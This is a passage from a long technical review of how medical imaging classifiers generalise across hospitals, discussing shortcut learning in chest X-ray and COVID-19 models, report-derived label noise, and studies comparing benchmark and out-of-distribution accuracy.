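Even when the change of hospital does cause a model's score to fall, the fall alone doesn't show which model to choose, because a rival with a lower benchmark score may have lost just as much. Comparing models on a few dozen patients gives little evidence either. Of the breast-mass networks, IAIA-BL scored lower than ProtoPNet at Duke and higher at Emory, but chance could easily have produced this reversal.

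Trends over time have the same weakness. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a meta-analysis of models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour, found that internal AUROC rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUROC drifted down. Developers could have produced this pattern by improving performance at their own hospitals at the expense of others, but later teams could also have produced it by choosing harder outside tests, since the models, hospitals and patients all changed from study to study.

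### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known investigation of why scores fall is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained the same type of network on chest X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network only for testing. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases in which the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

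The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training films | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did clearly worse at the other large one. Their scores also fell at Indiana, but by no more than chance could explain. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real difference. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training films, doesn't explain the results, because Zech and colleagues stopped training when the score on separate films stopped improving, and they measured all the internal scores on patients the network had not seen. But those separate films came from the same hospitals as the training films, so stopping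 early gave no protection against a hospital-specific cue.

The network trained on films from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.733 on the NIH films alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks. Its advantage on the mixed set came from pairs of films from different hospitals. More than 90% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH, so scoring every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film ranks most pairs of pneumonia and non-pneumonia films correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule, which ignores the image, has an AUROC of 0.861.

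A network can easily learn such a rule. When the researchers trained one to identify the hospital each film came from, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of the Indiana films. The metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the film helped, but cropping them out wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

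Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable films taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 films. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained and tested only at Mount Sinai could score higher by recognising the scanner.

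The network trained on both hospitals had the largest gap, from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana, but it also had the highest score at Indiana. A buyer there who avoided large gaps would have rejected the model with the best result. Its lead over the others is uncertain with so few cases, but there is no sign that its higher internal score meant a lower score at Indiana.

### The experiment that comes closest to a trade-off

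Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those cases that came from each hospital varied between sets. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on other patients from the same set and on the Indiana films.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
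|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal rates, knowing the hospital did not help prediction, and the network scored about the same inside and outside. In the most unequal set, a rule based only on the hospital would have an AUROC of about 0.76, slightly more than the balanced network achieved from the films. The network trained on that set scored 0.160 higher than the balanced one internally and 0.091 lower at Indiana. The five networks ranked in exactly the reverse order at Indiana, so a team that chose its training data by internal score would have picked the worst of the five for that hospital.

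This part of the study comes closest to a trade-off, and it fits the marker example from the theory. The hospital cue may also add noise at Indiana if films that happen to resemble Mount Sinai's get higher scores whether or not the patient is ill.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are imprecise. The 95% interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most skewed one. Second, the paper's significance tests compare each network's internal score with its Indiana score, so they establish those gaps but not the differences between networks at Indiana. The paper tested all five networks on the same Indiana films, so a direct comparison would be more precise than the overlapping intervals suggest.

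The other weakness, which matters more for the question of optimisation, is that the internal test set changed together with the training set. The internal score therefore rose partly because hospital identity had become useful in the test. A developer who tunes a model for CheXpert works with a fixed test set and usually with fixed training data. The experiment shows what confounded data can do to a network, but not whether optimising harder for one benchmark has the same effect.

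The network trained on all the films from both hospitals did best at Indiana, even though the hospital cue was more useful in those films, where it scored 0.861 alone, than in the five experimental sets. That network learned from a pool of more than 150,000 films with nearly 16,000 pneumonia cases, whereas each experimental set had 1,000 cases. The benefit of the additional data probably outweighed the harm from the shortcut.

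### COVID-19 and the source of the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers accidentally created the kind of link between hospital and disease that researchers had created on purpose in the pneumonia experiment. Films of infected patients were scarce, so developers gathered them from scientific papers and websites, and took the uninfected films from older public collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 COVID-19 films in an online repository and the whole of ChestX-ray14. In such a dataset, any systematic difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek explains in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can then "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease.

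The network did well on new films from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on a dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish films also did poorly on the original dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. But the uninfected Spanish films all came from PadChest, a dataset collected at one hospital, while the infected ones came from several hospitals and from different years.

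The researchers tested other explanations for the fall. Large networks might be especially prone to learning shortcuts, but the gap was no smaller for two simpler models. The two datasets might also define the disease differently. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious signs, while a Spanish patient with a positive laboratory test might have clear lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

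They also altered the films directly without changing any lung disease, which gives better evidence of a shortcut than any fall in score. They swapped the small markers that label the patient's left or right side between an uninfected patient's film and an infected patient's film. The network's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another uninfected patient's film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in the COVID-19 films, and the estimated odds rose about 700-fold.

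The fall in score may understate how much the network relied on shortcuts, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. For example, the patient's position differed between infected and uninfected films in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on films from either dataset. Either feature could help predict COVID-19 if it differed between infected and uninfected patients, for instance if more of the infected patients were men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the network's performance. A good score in Valencia would therefore not have shown that the network was free of shortcuts, just as the marker in the theoretical example went undetected at hospital C.

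### Shortcuts learned early in training

In the marker example, stopping training early helped only if the model learned the shortcut last. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, found signs that networks learn shortcuts at the start of training. They measured prediction depth, the layer after which a network's answer for an image no longer changes. To find the answer at each layer, they took a vote among the labels of the training images that the network represented most similarly. Easier cues settle the answer in fewer layers.

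Researchers trained a network on NIH films to detect a collapsed lung, which is difficult even for radiologists. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers for many films already settled at layer 4 or layer 40. Heat maps indicated that the early layers were responding to irrelevant marks and to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The number of films whose answers settled at these two layers stayed about the same during the rest of training, while the number that settled only at layer 88 grew. The network seems to have learned the easy cues almost immediately and the harder ones later.

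The finished network had an AUROC of 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 0.74 when they didn't, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. Some of this difference may arise because doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see. A test at an outside hospital might well not reveal a network's reliance on drains, because hospitals everywhere use them.

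Murali and colleagues also argue that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real signs. In an experiment with everyday images, they placed one small picture above another. Both predicted the label during training, but only the bottom one counted as the real sign. When the top picture was harder to classify than the bottom one, accuracy stayed above 98% with the top picture blanked out. When the top picture was easier, the networks relied largely on it, and average accuracy without it fell to between 50% and 69% (guessing would give 50%).

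Hospital markers, drains and scanner differences are all easy to recognise, so a network has probably learned them long before its benchmark score peaks. The last few points of the score are therefore less likely to come from such cues, although subtler ones could still enter late. Researchers could check this by saving copies of a network throughout training and testing each one at an outside hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained each network for 30 passes through the data and kept the copy with the highest AUROC on films from the training sources. If one of the other 29 copies had done better in Valencia, that would have been evidence of a trade-off.

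## How differences in labelling change a model's score

Public datasets usually differ in their labelling as well as their images. If two datasets define pneumonia differently, a model's score can fall from one to the other even if it reads the images from both hospitals equally well. Chest X-ray datasets are prone to this problem because most of their labels come from programs that search radiology reports, and these programs follow different rules.

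### From report to label

The CheXpert labeller reads only the impression, the part of a report that summarises the main findings. It looks for phrases from a long list, which radiologists compiled to cover the many ways of mentioning each finding. It then classifies each mention by applying some rules for uncertainty, then the rules for negation, then further rules for uncertainty. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters for a phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (collapsed lung), because a program that began with negation would match "exclude" and record that the patient has no pneumothorax.

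Finally, the labeller combines the mentions of each finding into one label for the whole study. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. It stays blank if the impression doesn't mention the finding. "No Finding" is positive only when no pathology is positive or uncertain.

Irvin and colleagues show how the labeller handles a report that describes a pattern that could come from infection or old scarring, rules out consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and mentions old rib fractures. The labeller marks lung opacity and fracture as positive, pneumonia as uncertain and consolidation as negative, and leaves atelectasis blank.

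For the NIH dataset, Wang and colleagues used two existing text-mining tools to search both the impression and the longer findings section of each radiology report. Their rules discard negated and uncertain mentions, so an X-ray is labelled "no pneumonia" whether the radiologist was unsure about pneumonia, ruled it out or didn't mention it.

The lists of findings differ too. The NIH list separates nodules from larger masses, while CheXpert has a single label for lung lesions. CheXpert has a broad "lung opacity" label, while the NIH list has "infiltration". Labels with similar names can also cover different findings. The NIH team's definition of "effusion" includes fluid around the heart, whereas CheXpert's "pleural effusion" means fluid around the lungs.

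Updating a labelling program can also change the labels a great deal. When Wang and colleagues extended their list from eight findings to 14, they updated the text mining too. The number of images grew by only 3%, but the number labelled with a nodule rose from 1,971 to 6,323.

### One film, several labels

Irvin and colleagues say that the phrase "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation" is very common in Stanford's reports. The table shows how a film would be labelled if its report contained this phrase and mentioned neither finding elsewhere.

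| Procedure | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeller | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| CheXpert, counting uncertain as positive | Yes | Yes |
| CheXpert, counting uncertain as negative | No | No |
| NIH rules | No | No |
| Radiologists looking at the film, in many such cases | Yes | No |

Developers who use CheXpert have to decide how to treat its uncertain labels, which outnumber the positive labels for some findings. In the training data, 2.4% of studies are labelled positive for pneumonia and 8.3% are labelled uncertain. Counting the uncertain studies as positive more than quadruples the number of studies labelled positive for pneumonia.

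In another example from the NIH paper, a report describes consolidation and infiltrates without using the word "pneumonia". The program labelled the film with pneumonia and infiltration, perhaps because consolidation was not yet on its list of labels. CheXpert's rules would mark consolidation positive and probably leave pneumonia blank. A model that reported consolidation but not pneumonia on this film would therefore be scored as correct under CheXpert's labels but wrong under the NIH labels.

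Some differences in labelling are mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a Boston report that the CheXpert labeller marked positive for pneumonia, although the report's impression is "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

### How well the labels match what radiologists see

The NIH program usually extracts the correct labels from reports. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label 900 NIH reports by hand, and measured against those labels, the program's precision and recall were both 94%. But a label can match the report and still describe the film poorly.

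*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) reports a check of 50 films for each NIH label. By the standards of ordinary clinical practice, the finding was visible in 70% of films labelled with effusion, 66% of those labelled with consolidation, 50% for pneumonia and 36% for infiltration. Accepting any plausible case raised pneumonia only to 60%. Emphysema had the lowest figures, 10% by the clinical standard and 14% by the looser one, because most of those films showed air under the skin, which doctors also call emphysema, and not the lung disease. These figures come from one radiologist working with reduced-quality images and no patient histories. They also cover only positive labels, so they don't show how many findings the labelling program missed.

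The same review found chest drains in 80% of the films labelled with a collapsed lung, and in many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed. The label may match the patient's diagnosis, but the drain is sometimes the only sign of it on the film. This may help explain why the network that Murali and colleagues studied relied on drains.

People who label reports disagree with people who label images in much the same way. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared the image labels for the 500 studies in the CheXpert test set with a radiologist's labels for the impression sections of the reports. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. The average kappa across eight labels was 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how they treated uncertain labels. Kappa was 0.51 to 0.61 for pleural effusion and 0.29 to 0.34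 for an enlarged heart.

A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found several causes. In 101 studies the image readers saw an enlarged heart that the report reader had marked as absent. Reports on intensive-care patients, who may have an X-ray every day, often leave out an enlarged heart unless it has changed. In 65 studies the report reader marked a pleural effusion that the image readers did not. The reporting radiologist could compare the film with earlier ones and write that an effusion had decreased, while the image readers saw too little fluid to count. The instructions also lowered agreement on broad categories such as lung opacity, because report readers marked only the most specific finding.

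*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 650 studies from Cambridge. The same two radiologists labelled both the reports and the films. They agreed closely with each other about whether a report described consolidation (kappa 0.94), but agreement between the report labels and the final film labels was only about 0.22. Labels from reports can therefore be highly reproducible and still differ from what radiologists see when they have only the film.

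Labels also depend on which section of the report they come from. In Boston reports, labels from the findings and impression sections agreed with an average kappa of only 0.31. The NIH program reads both sections and the CheXpert labeller reads one, so they would produce different labels even if their rules were otherwise identical.

Radiologists also disagree when they label from the films. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five radiologists saw atelectasis in 32 studies of the CheXpert test set. Jain and colleagues counted 153 in which a majority saw it, so most of the positive labels for atelectasis were not unanimous.

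### Separating changed labels from changed images

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, tried to find out which of the two makes scores fall between datasets. They trained networks of the same design on the NIH, PadChest, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections, using one film per patient and more than 200,000 films in total. They matched 18 findings across the datasets by reading the label descriptions. For each collection they averaged the outputs of three networks started from different random weights, then measured AUROC for every finding the training and test labels shared. They also reset the decision threshold on each test set, so that a badly placed threshold could not explain disagreements between networks.

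Their main argument is that some findings transferred better than others, even though all findings in a test set involve the same scanners and patients. If changed images were the whole problem, most findings should transfer poorly. An enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusion transferred well, and five others did reasonably well. Infiltration did worst, with inverted results between the NIH and PadChest. Networks trained on other datasets also did poorly on the NIH's pneumonia labels, although they did well on pneumonia elsewhere.

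More direct evidence comes from NIH films that other radiologists relabelled, because only the label changes. For pneumonia, the NIH labels and those from a Kaggle competition agreed with an F1 of 10%. The low agreement is mostly due to a difference in definition, because the competition's radiologists had marked lung opacity, which Cohen and colleagues counted as pneumonia. For lung opacity, the Kaggle labels and those from another relabelled set, from Google, agreed with an F1 of 73%.

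Cohen and colleagues then trained one network with a separate output for each combination of dataset and finding. They added a penalty that pushed the outputs for the same finding towards a common rule. For several findings, including mass, nodule and lung lesion, the network still used different rules for different datasets. This suggests that similar image features were labelled differently across datasets.

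The paper's conclusion that changed labels, not changed images, cause the problem goes further than the evidence. A nodule takes up less of a film than an enlarged heart, and the researchers shrank every film to 224 × 224 pixels, so a different scanner could easily affect detection of one more than the other. The relabelled films show that definitions differ, but not how much of any particular fall in score those differences explain.

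Cohen and colleagues also argue that better labelling programs may not help, because the existing ones agree. Two programs disagreed on at most 2.6% of the Boston reports for any finding. For rare findings, though, a small percentage of all reports can be a large share of the cases. Among the Boston films in the study, one program found 972 fractures and the other 696.

A model can fail to transfer between hospitals even when the same program labels the films from both. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on Boston films and tested them on Stanford films for six findings, using CheXpert's labeller for both sets. AUROC fell from 0.76–0.89 in Boston to 0.50–0.58 at Stanford, little better than guessing. A difference in labels can hardly explain this. The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, whose Boston-trained networks scored less than three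 points below Stanford-trained ones when tested at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan ran each design only once, and the same Boston networks scored anywhere from 0.49 to 0.86 on PadChest, so instability in the training or image processing may have contributed.

### Relabelling with language models

Researchers also use large language models in place of the older labelling programs. *Med-AR* (2026) describes new labels for the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert reports, with a longer list of findings. Labels from seven language models agreed well on the main groups of findings, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.98, but less well on a mixed group of other findings (0.56). The team chose Gemini 3 Flash to label all the reports because it extracted findings more inclusively than the others. This choice raises the number of positive labels. There were no expert labels for comparison, so errors shared by all seven models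 could have gone unnoticed.

*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes a similar project on 24,434 reports in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. Labels from GPT-5.4 agreed almost perfectly with the original labels on the six findings where agreement was highest (kappas of at least 0.956).

Language models can remove mistakes such as the false pneumonia in the Boston report and apply one list of findings to several hospitals, but they can't identify an enlarged heart that the radiologist never mentioned. Since two radiologists already agreed almost completely on which Cambridge reports described consolidation, reading those reports more accurately would do little to make the labels match the films.

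Jain and colleagues trained a language model to predict from a report what radiologists would see on the film, using an image network's outputs as training labels. The model's labels matched those of radiologists who read the films better than a radiologist's labels from the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1. For example, the model can learn that certain reports tend to accompany films with an enlarged heart, even when the reports don't mention one.

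### The same readings with different scores

Suppose a model detects 80% of the films that show a finding (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that don't (its specificity). If 300 films in 1,000 show the finding, the model flags 240 of them, misses 60 and raises 70 false alarms. Its F1 is

2 × 240 / (2 × 240 + 70 + 60) = 0.79

As in the earlier example of collapsed lungs, F1 falls when the finding is rarer: with 50 positive films in 1,000, it is 0.43. For any prevalence p, this model's F1 is

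F1 = 1.6p / (1.7p + 0.1)

With the uncertain CheXpert labels counted as negative, the prevalence of pneumonia is 2.4% and the formula gives 0.28. With them counted as positive, it gives 0.61. (Real sensitivity and specificity would change somewhat too, since doubtful films are harder.)

AUROC doesn't change with prevalence alone. If a model outputs only yes or no and ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 at both prevalences.

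A change of definition is different because it moves particular films between the positive and negative groups. Suppose that 100 of the 300 positives among the 1,000 films are borderline, and that the model flags 60 of those 100. The table compares three ways of labelling the films, with the model's outputs unchanged.

| Labels | Positive films | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 count as positive | 300 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
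| The 100 borderline films count as negative | 200 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Reports omit the finding in 100 films at random | 200 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Excluding borderline films lowers F1 but raises AUROC, because the remaining positives are easier to detect. Randomly omitting findings from the labels lowers both, because the model's correct detections of those findings are counted as false positives.

Fytas and colleagues scored many models on the same Cambridge films, using labels experts made from the films and labels experts made from the reports. For consolidation, the average AUROC was 0.77 with the film labels and 0.71 with the report labels, a difference of 0.06 with no change of hospital. By comparison, about half of Yu and colleagues' algorithms lost at least 0.05 on outside data.

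Different labels can also change the order of the models. For pleural effusion, the models ranked almost identically under the two sets of labels, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means the same order). For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among models that had learned from images and report text together before further training on Cambridge films. These models included several of the best performers. When models rank differently on two datasets, the labels may therefore be part of the reason.

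### When a fall can count against the model

A comparison between datasets should include only findings that mean the same thing in both. Deciding which categories match takes judgement, because names alone aren't enough. Rafferty and Rajan, for example, combined the NIH's mass and nodule labels to match CheXpert's lung lesion label, on a radiologist's advice, and left out infiltration as too vague. Ideally, the same radiologists would label a sample of films from each hospital, with the same instructions and the same access to patient histories. The score should be AUROC, or sensitivity and specificity reported separately, not macro-F1. Even then, a model's score could fall because the new hospital's cases are harder.

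Few published comparisons meet these conditions. For instance, Berger and colleagues reduced the NIH labels to nine categories to match CheXpert's, but they compared macro-F1 scores. The difference between ChexReason's two scores therefore doesn't by itself measure how much worse it is at interpreting NIH films.

However, a model may be over-optimised even when differences in labelling caused its score to fall. No hospital treats patients according to CheXpert's 14 categories, so a model may fit them too closely even if it has learned nothing about Stanford's scanners. For example, reports on intensive-care films often omit an enlarged heart. A model could score higher against labels taken from these reports by lowering its estimated probability of this finding whenever it detects breathing tubes, but it would then miss enlarged hearts in very sick patients. These omissions follow a pattern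 that a model can learn, unlike the random errors that models memorise in the theory of label noise.

Oakden-Rayner warns that such a failure is hard to notice when the same program produced both the training and test labels. The CheXpert test set offers some protection because its labels come from the images, but the NIH test labels come from reports. Cohen and colleagues recommend describing a model's output as, for example, "NIH Pneumonia". They also advise against further training on a hospital's own labels, because the model may only be learning local reporting habits. On this view, some of the benefit that Van Uden and colleagues found from local training might disappear if radiologists relabelled the test films.

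Radiologists' labels on films from both hospitals would help show what further training has taught a model. If the training raises the model's score against the program's labels but leaves its scores against the radiologists' labels unchanged, the model has only learned a labelling scheme. If its scores against the radiologists' labels fall, the training has made it worse at recognising what radiologists see.

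## Comparisons of many models: does the benchmark ranking hold elsewhere?

On Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides, a model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of its accuracy at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* compares networks of many designs, all trained from scratch. Among those with a benchmark score (in-distribution accuracy) of 95%, accuracy at the outside hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

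The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so luck in individual runs doesn't explain it. Starting from networks pretrained on everyday photographs didn't strengthen the link between the two scores. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread considerably but didn't remove it. It probably helps because the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue.

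Some of the spread may come from the test set, whose 85,054 patches from the outside hospital come from only ten slides. A model that misreads the stain on one slide may get thousands of patches wrong. The researchers imitated this with CIFAR-10 photographs by building test sets from altered copies of a few images. Accuracy on new data then varied much more between models. It varied less when they built the training set this way instead. A score of 50% at the outside hospital may therefore exaggerate how badly a model would do on that hospital's other slides.

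Either way, the benchmark score can't choose between these models, which is a ranking failure but not evidence of a trade-off.

### Longer training on Camelyon17

Teney and colleagues looked for a trade-off on the same slides. They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the WILDS team had trained with different random seeds. In each network, they froze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, and retrained that layer from scratch. They used ten training lengths, from one to ten passes through the data, and ten seeds for each length, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.

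Within nearly all ten networks, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. This pattern came from the number of training passes, and the retraining seed made little difference. This is close to the before-and-after comparison needed to show a trade-off, because the features and training data stay the same and only the length of training changes.

The ID scores of these 1,000 models lay in a narrow range, so some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty when layers in the same group relied on the same features. This produced another 24,000 models, some of which had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than any of the first 1,000. In the plots, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and then falls. They suggest that models beyond the peak are overfitting to the hospitals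 that supplied their training data.

Earlier comparisons had missed the falling part. In a large study, for instance, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported a vertical line for this dataset. An example with invented numbers shows how a comparison can miss the falling part.

| Network | ID / OOD accuracy after 2 passes | ID / OOD accuracy after 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% / 72% | 97.4% / 70% |
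| 2 | 97.0% / 82% | 97.4% / 80% |
| 3 | 97.0% / 92% | 97.4% / 90% |

In each network, longer training raises ID accuracy by 0.4 points and lowers OOD accuracy by 2 points. A researcher who compares only fully trained models sees just the last column, where the three models have the same ID accuracy but OOD accuracies from 70% to 90%, so the points form a vertical line. Plotting both columns together would still mostly hide the 2-point drop within each network, because OOD accuracy differs by 10 points between networks. Teney and colleagues reproduced the vertical line from their own data by keeping only the models trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together.

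Choosing models by ID score has the same effect. Many studies keep only the copy of each network with the highest ID accuracy before comparing ID with OOD performance, so the comparison omits any earlier copy that did better at the outside hospital.

This is the best evidence of a trade-off in medical images so far, but it covers a narrow case, because only the last layer of the network changed and developers usually train the whole network. The trade-off is also not inevitable on these slides. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on this dataset, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat all of their models on both ID and OOD data. They also examined five other datasets, and in four of them OOD scores fell to some extent as ID scores rose. In the fifth, the only medical one, hospital records were used to predict whether patients would soon be readmitted, and the two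 scores mostly rose together. However, its OOD data came from a later period, not from another hospital.

The choice of outside hospital matters too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 944 models on Camelyon17 and tested them at two hospitals that had supplied no training data. The hospitals' patch counts, 129,838 and 146,722, show that neither is the hospital in the experiments above. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.99 at one hospital and 0.80 at the other (1 would be a perfect rising line and −1 a perfect falling one).

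Those reassuring figures depend partly on which models the researchers included. A few very weak models that do badly everywhere can produce a high correlation even if the benchmark doesn't predict how the better models rank elsewhere. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is less sensitive to this. It was 0.81 at the first hospital and 0.48 at the second. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the better of two randomly chosen models on the benchmark would also be better at the first hospital about four times in five, and at the second about two times in three.

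### 1,800 chest X-ray models

The same study includes the largest comparison of chest X-ray models. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to decide whether a film shows any finding at all, using films from CheXpert, the NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. For the outside test, they used 71,433 films from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. The models ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to recent vision transformers, and differed in their settings and in whether they had been pretrained on other images.

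Across all the Boston films, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. By the same bell-curve calculation, the model with the higher ID score was also better in Boston in about 83% of pairs. A developer who picked the model with the highest ID score, without any Boston data, would probably have chosen well.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that a higher benchmark score generally means worse performance elsewhere. But it may overstate how well ordinary leaderboards predict that performance, because this benchmark combined films from four sources in different countries. A cue peculiar to one hospital would have raised a model's score less here than on a leaderboard that uses only Stanford's films.

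Salaudeen and colleagues then asked whether the better models do worse on some groups of films, which the average would hide. A small invented example illustrates this.

| Model | ID accuracy | Films 1–2 | Films 3–4 | Films 5–6 | All six films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 right | 0 right | 2 right | 2 right |
| B | 80% | 2 right | 0 right | 1 right | 3 right |
| C | 90% | 2 right | 2 right | 0 right | 4 right |

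Over all six films, the models with higher ID accuracy do better. On films 5 and 6 the order is reversed.

Their method, OODSelect, searches for such films automatically. It starts from a table showing which films each model classified correctly. The researcher decides how many films to select, say S. The program gives every film a weight between 0 and 1 and calculates each model's accuracy on the weighted films. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to make this quantity as low as possible:

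correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted films) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The first term pushes the program towards films on which the better models do worse. The second is a penalty that keeps the number of films close to S, and λ sets its strength. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the program may not find the most extreme one.

The table gives the correlations from the paper's appendix for subsets of several sizes. It also gives the results when the researchers picked films at random, or those that the most models got wrong.

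| Boston films selected | Share of all films | OODSelect | Random films | Most misclassified films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7% | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 40,000 | 56% | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The paper's main text gives a stronger correlation of −0.60 for 55,000 films. Both correlations are negative, so models with higher ID accuracy tended to be less accurate on more than three-quarters of the films.

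A model can do worse than another on most of the films and still do better overall if it does much better on the rest. Suppose one model is 1 percentage point less accurate than another on the 55,000 selected films, so it gets 550 fewer right. To be 2 points more accurate on the full set, it needs about 1,430 more correct answers in total. It must therefore get about 1,980 more right on the other 16,433 films, a lead of about 12 points.

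### Could the subset be an accident?

A program that searches 71,433 films for a negative correlation might find one that depends on lucky guesses by the models. To test for this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the films, 20% to tune the method and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations. The negative correlation persisted in the last group, where it would have disappeared if it had come from lucky guesses by the first. They also ran a stricter test that kept each family of model designs within a single group. The correlations were weaker, but the conclusion stayed the same. Rank correlations gave similar results, so a few unusual models weren't responsible.

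The random subsets rule out another simple explanation, that small test sets give unreliable correlations. OODSelect also mostly isn't just finding difficult films, because the correlation on the most misclassified films was usually near zero or positive. However, it fell to −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified films, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern in smaller subsets.

These checks show that the falling pattern is real, but they don't establish its cause. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to shortcuts, but labelling could also explain it. If a film has the wrong label, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong, so better models should do worse on mislabelled films. Differences in how findings are defined would have the same effect. Under the NIH rules, a film with only possible pneumonia counts as showing no finding, but under CheXpert's scheme, which the Boston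 labels follow, it does not. A model that learned the NIH convention well would therefore score worse on such films in Boston. The check with misclassified films can't fully rule out the labelling explanation, since weak models may get many of these films right by chance.

Two other results make it less likely that labels are the whole explanation. The share of films labelled "No Finding" was 39% in the subset and 38% overall, so the program hadn't simply selected one of the two classes. The researchers also tested general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without training them on any of these films. Those with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate on the selected films (a correlation of 0.94). If most of the selected films had wrong labels, the better of these models should do worse on them too. But models without training for the task may differ mainly in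 how readily they report a finding, so the correlation is only weak evidence against the label explanation.

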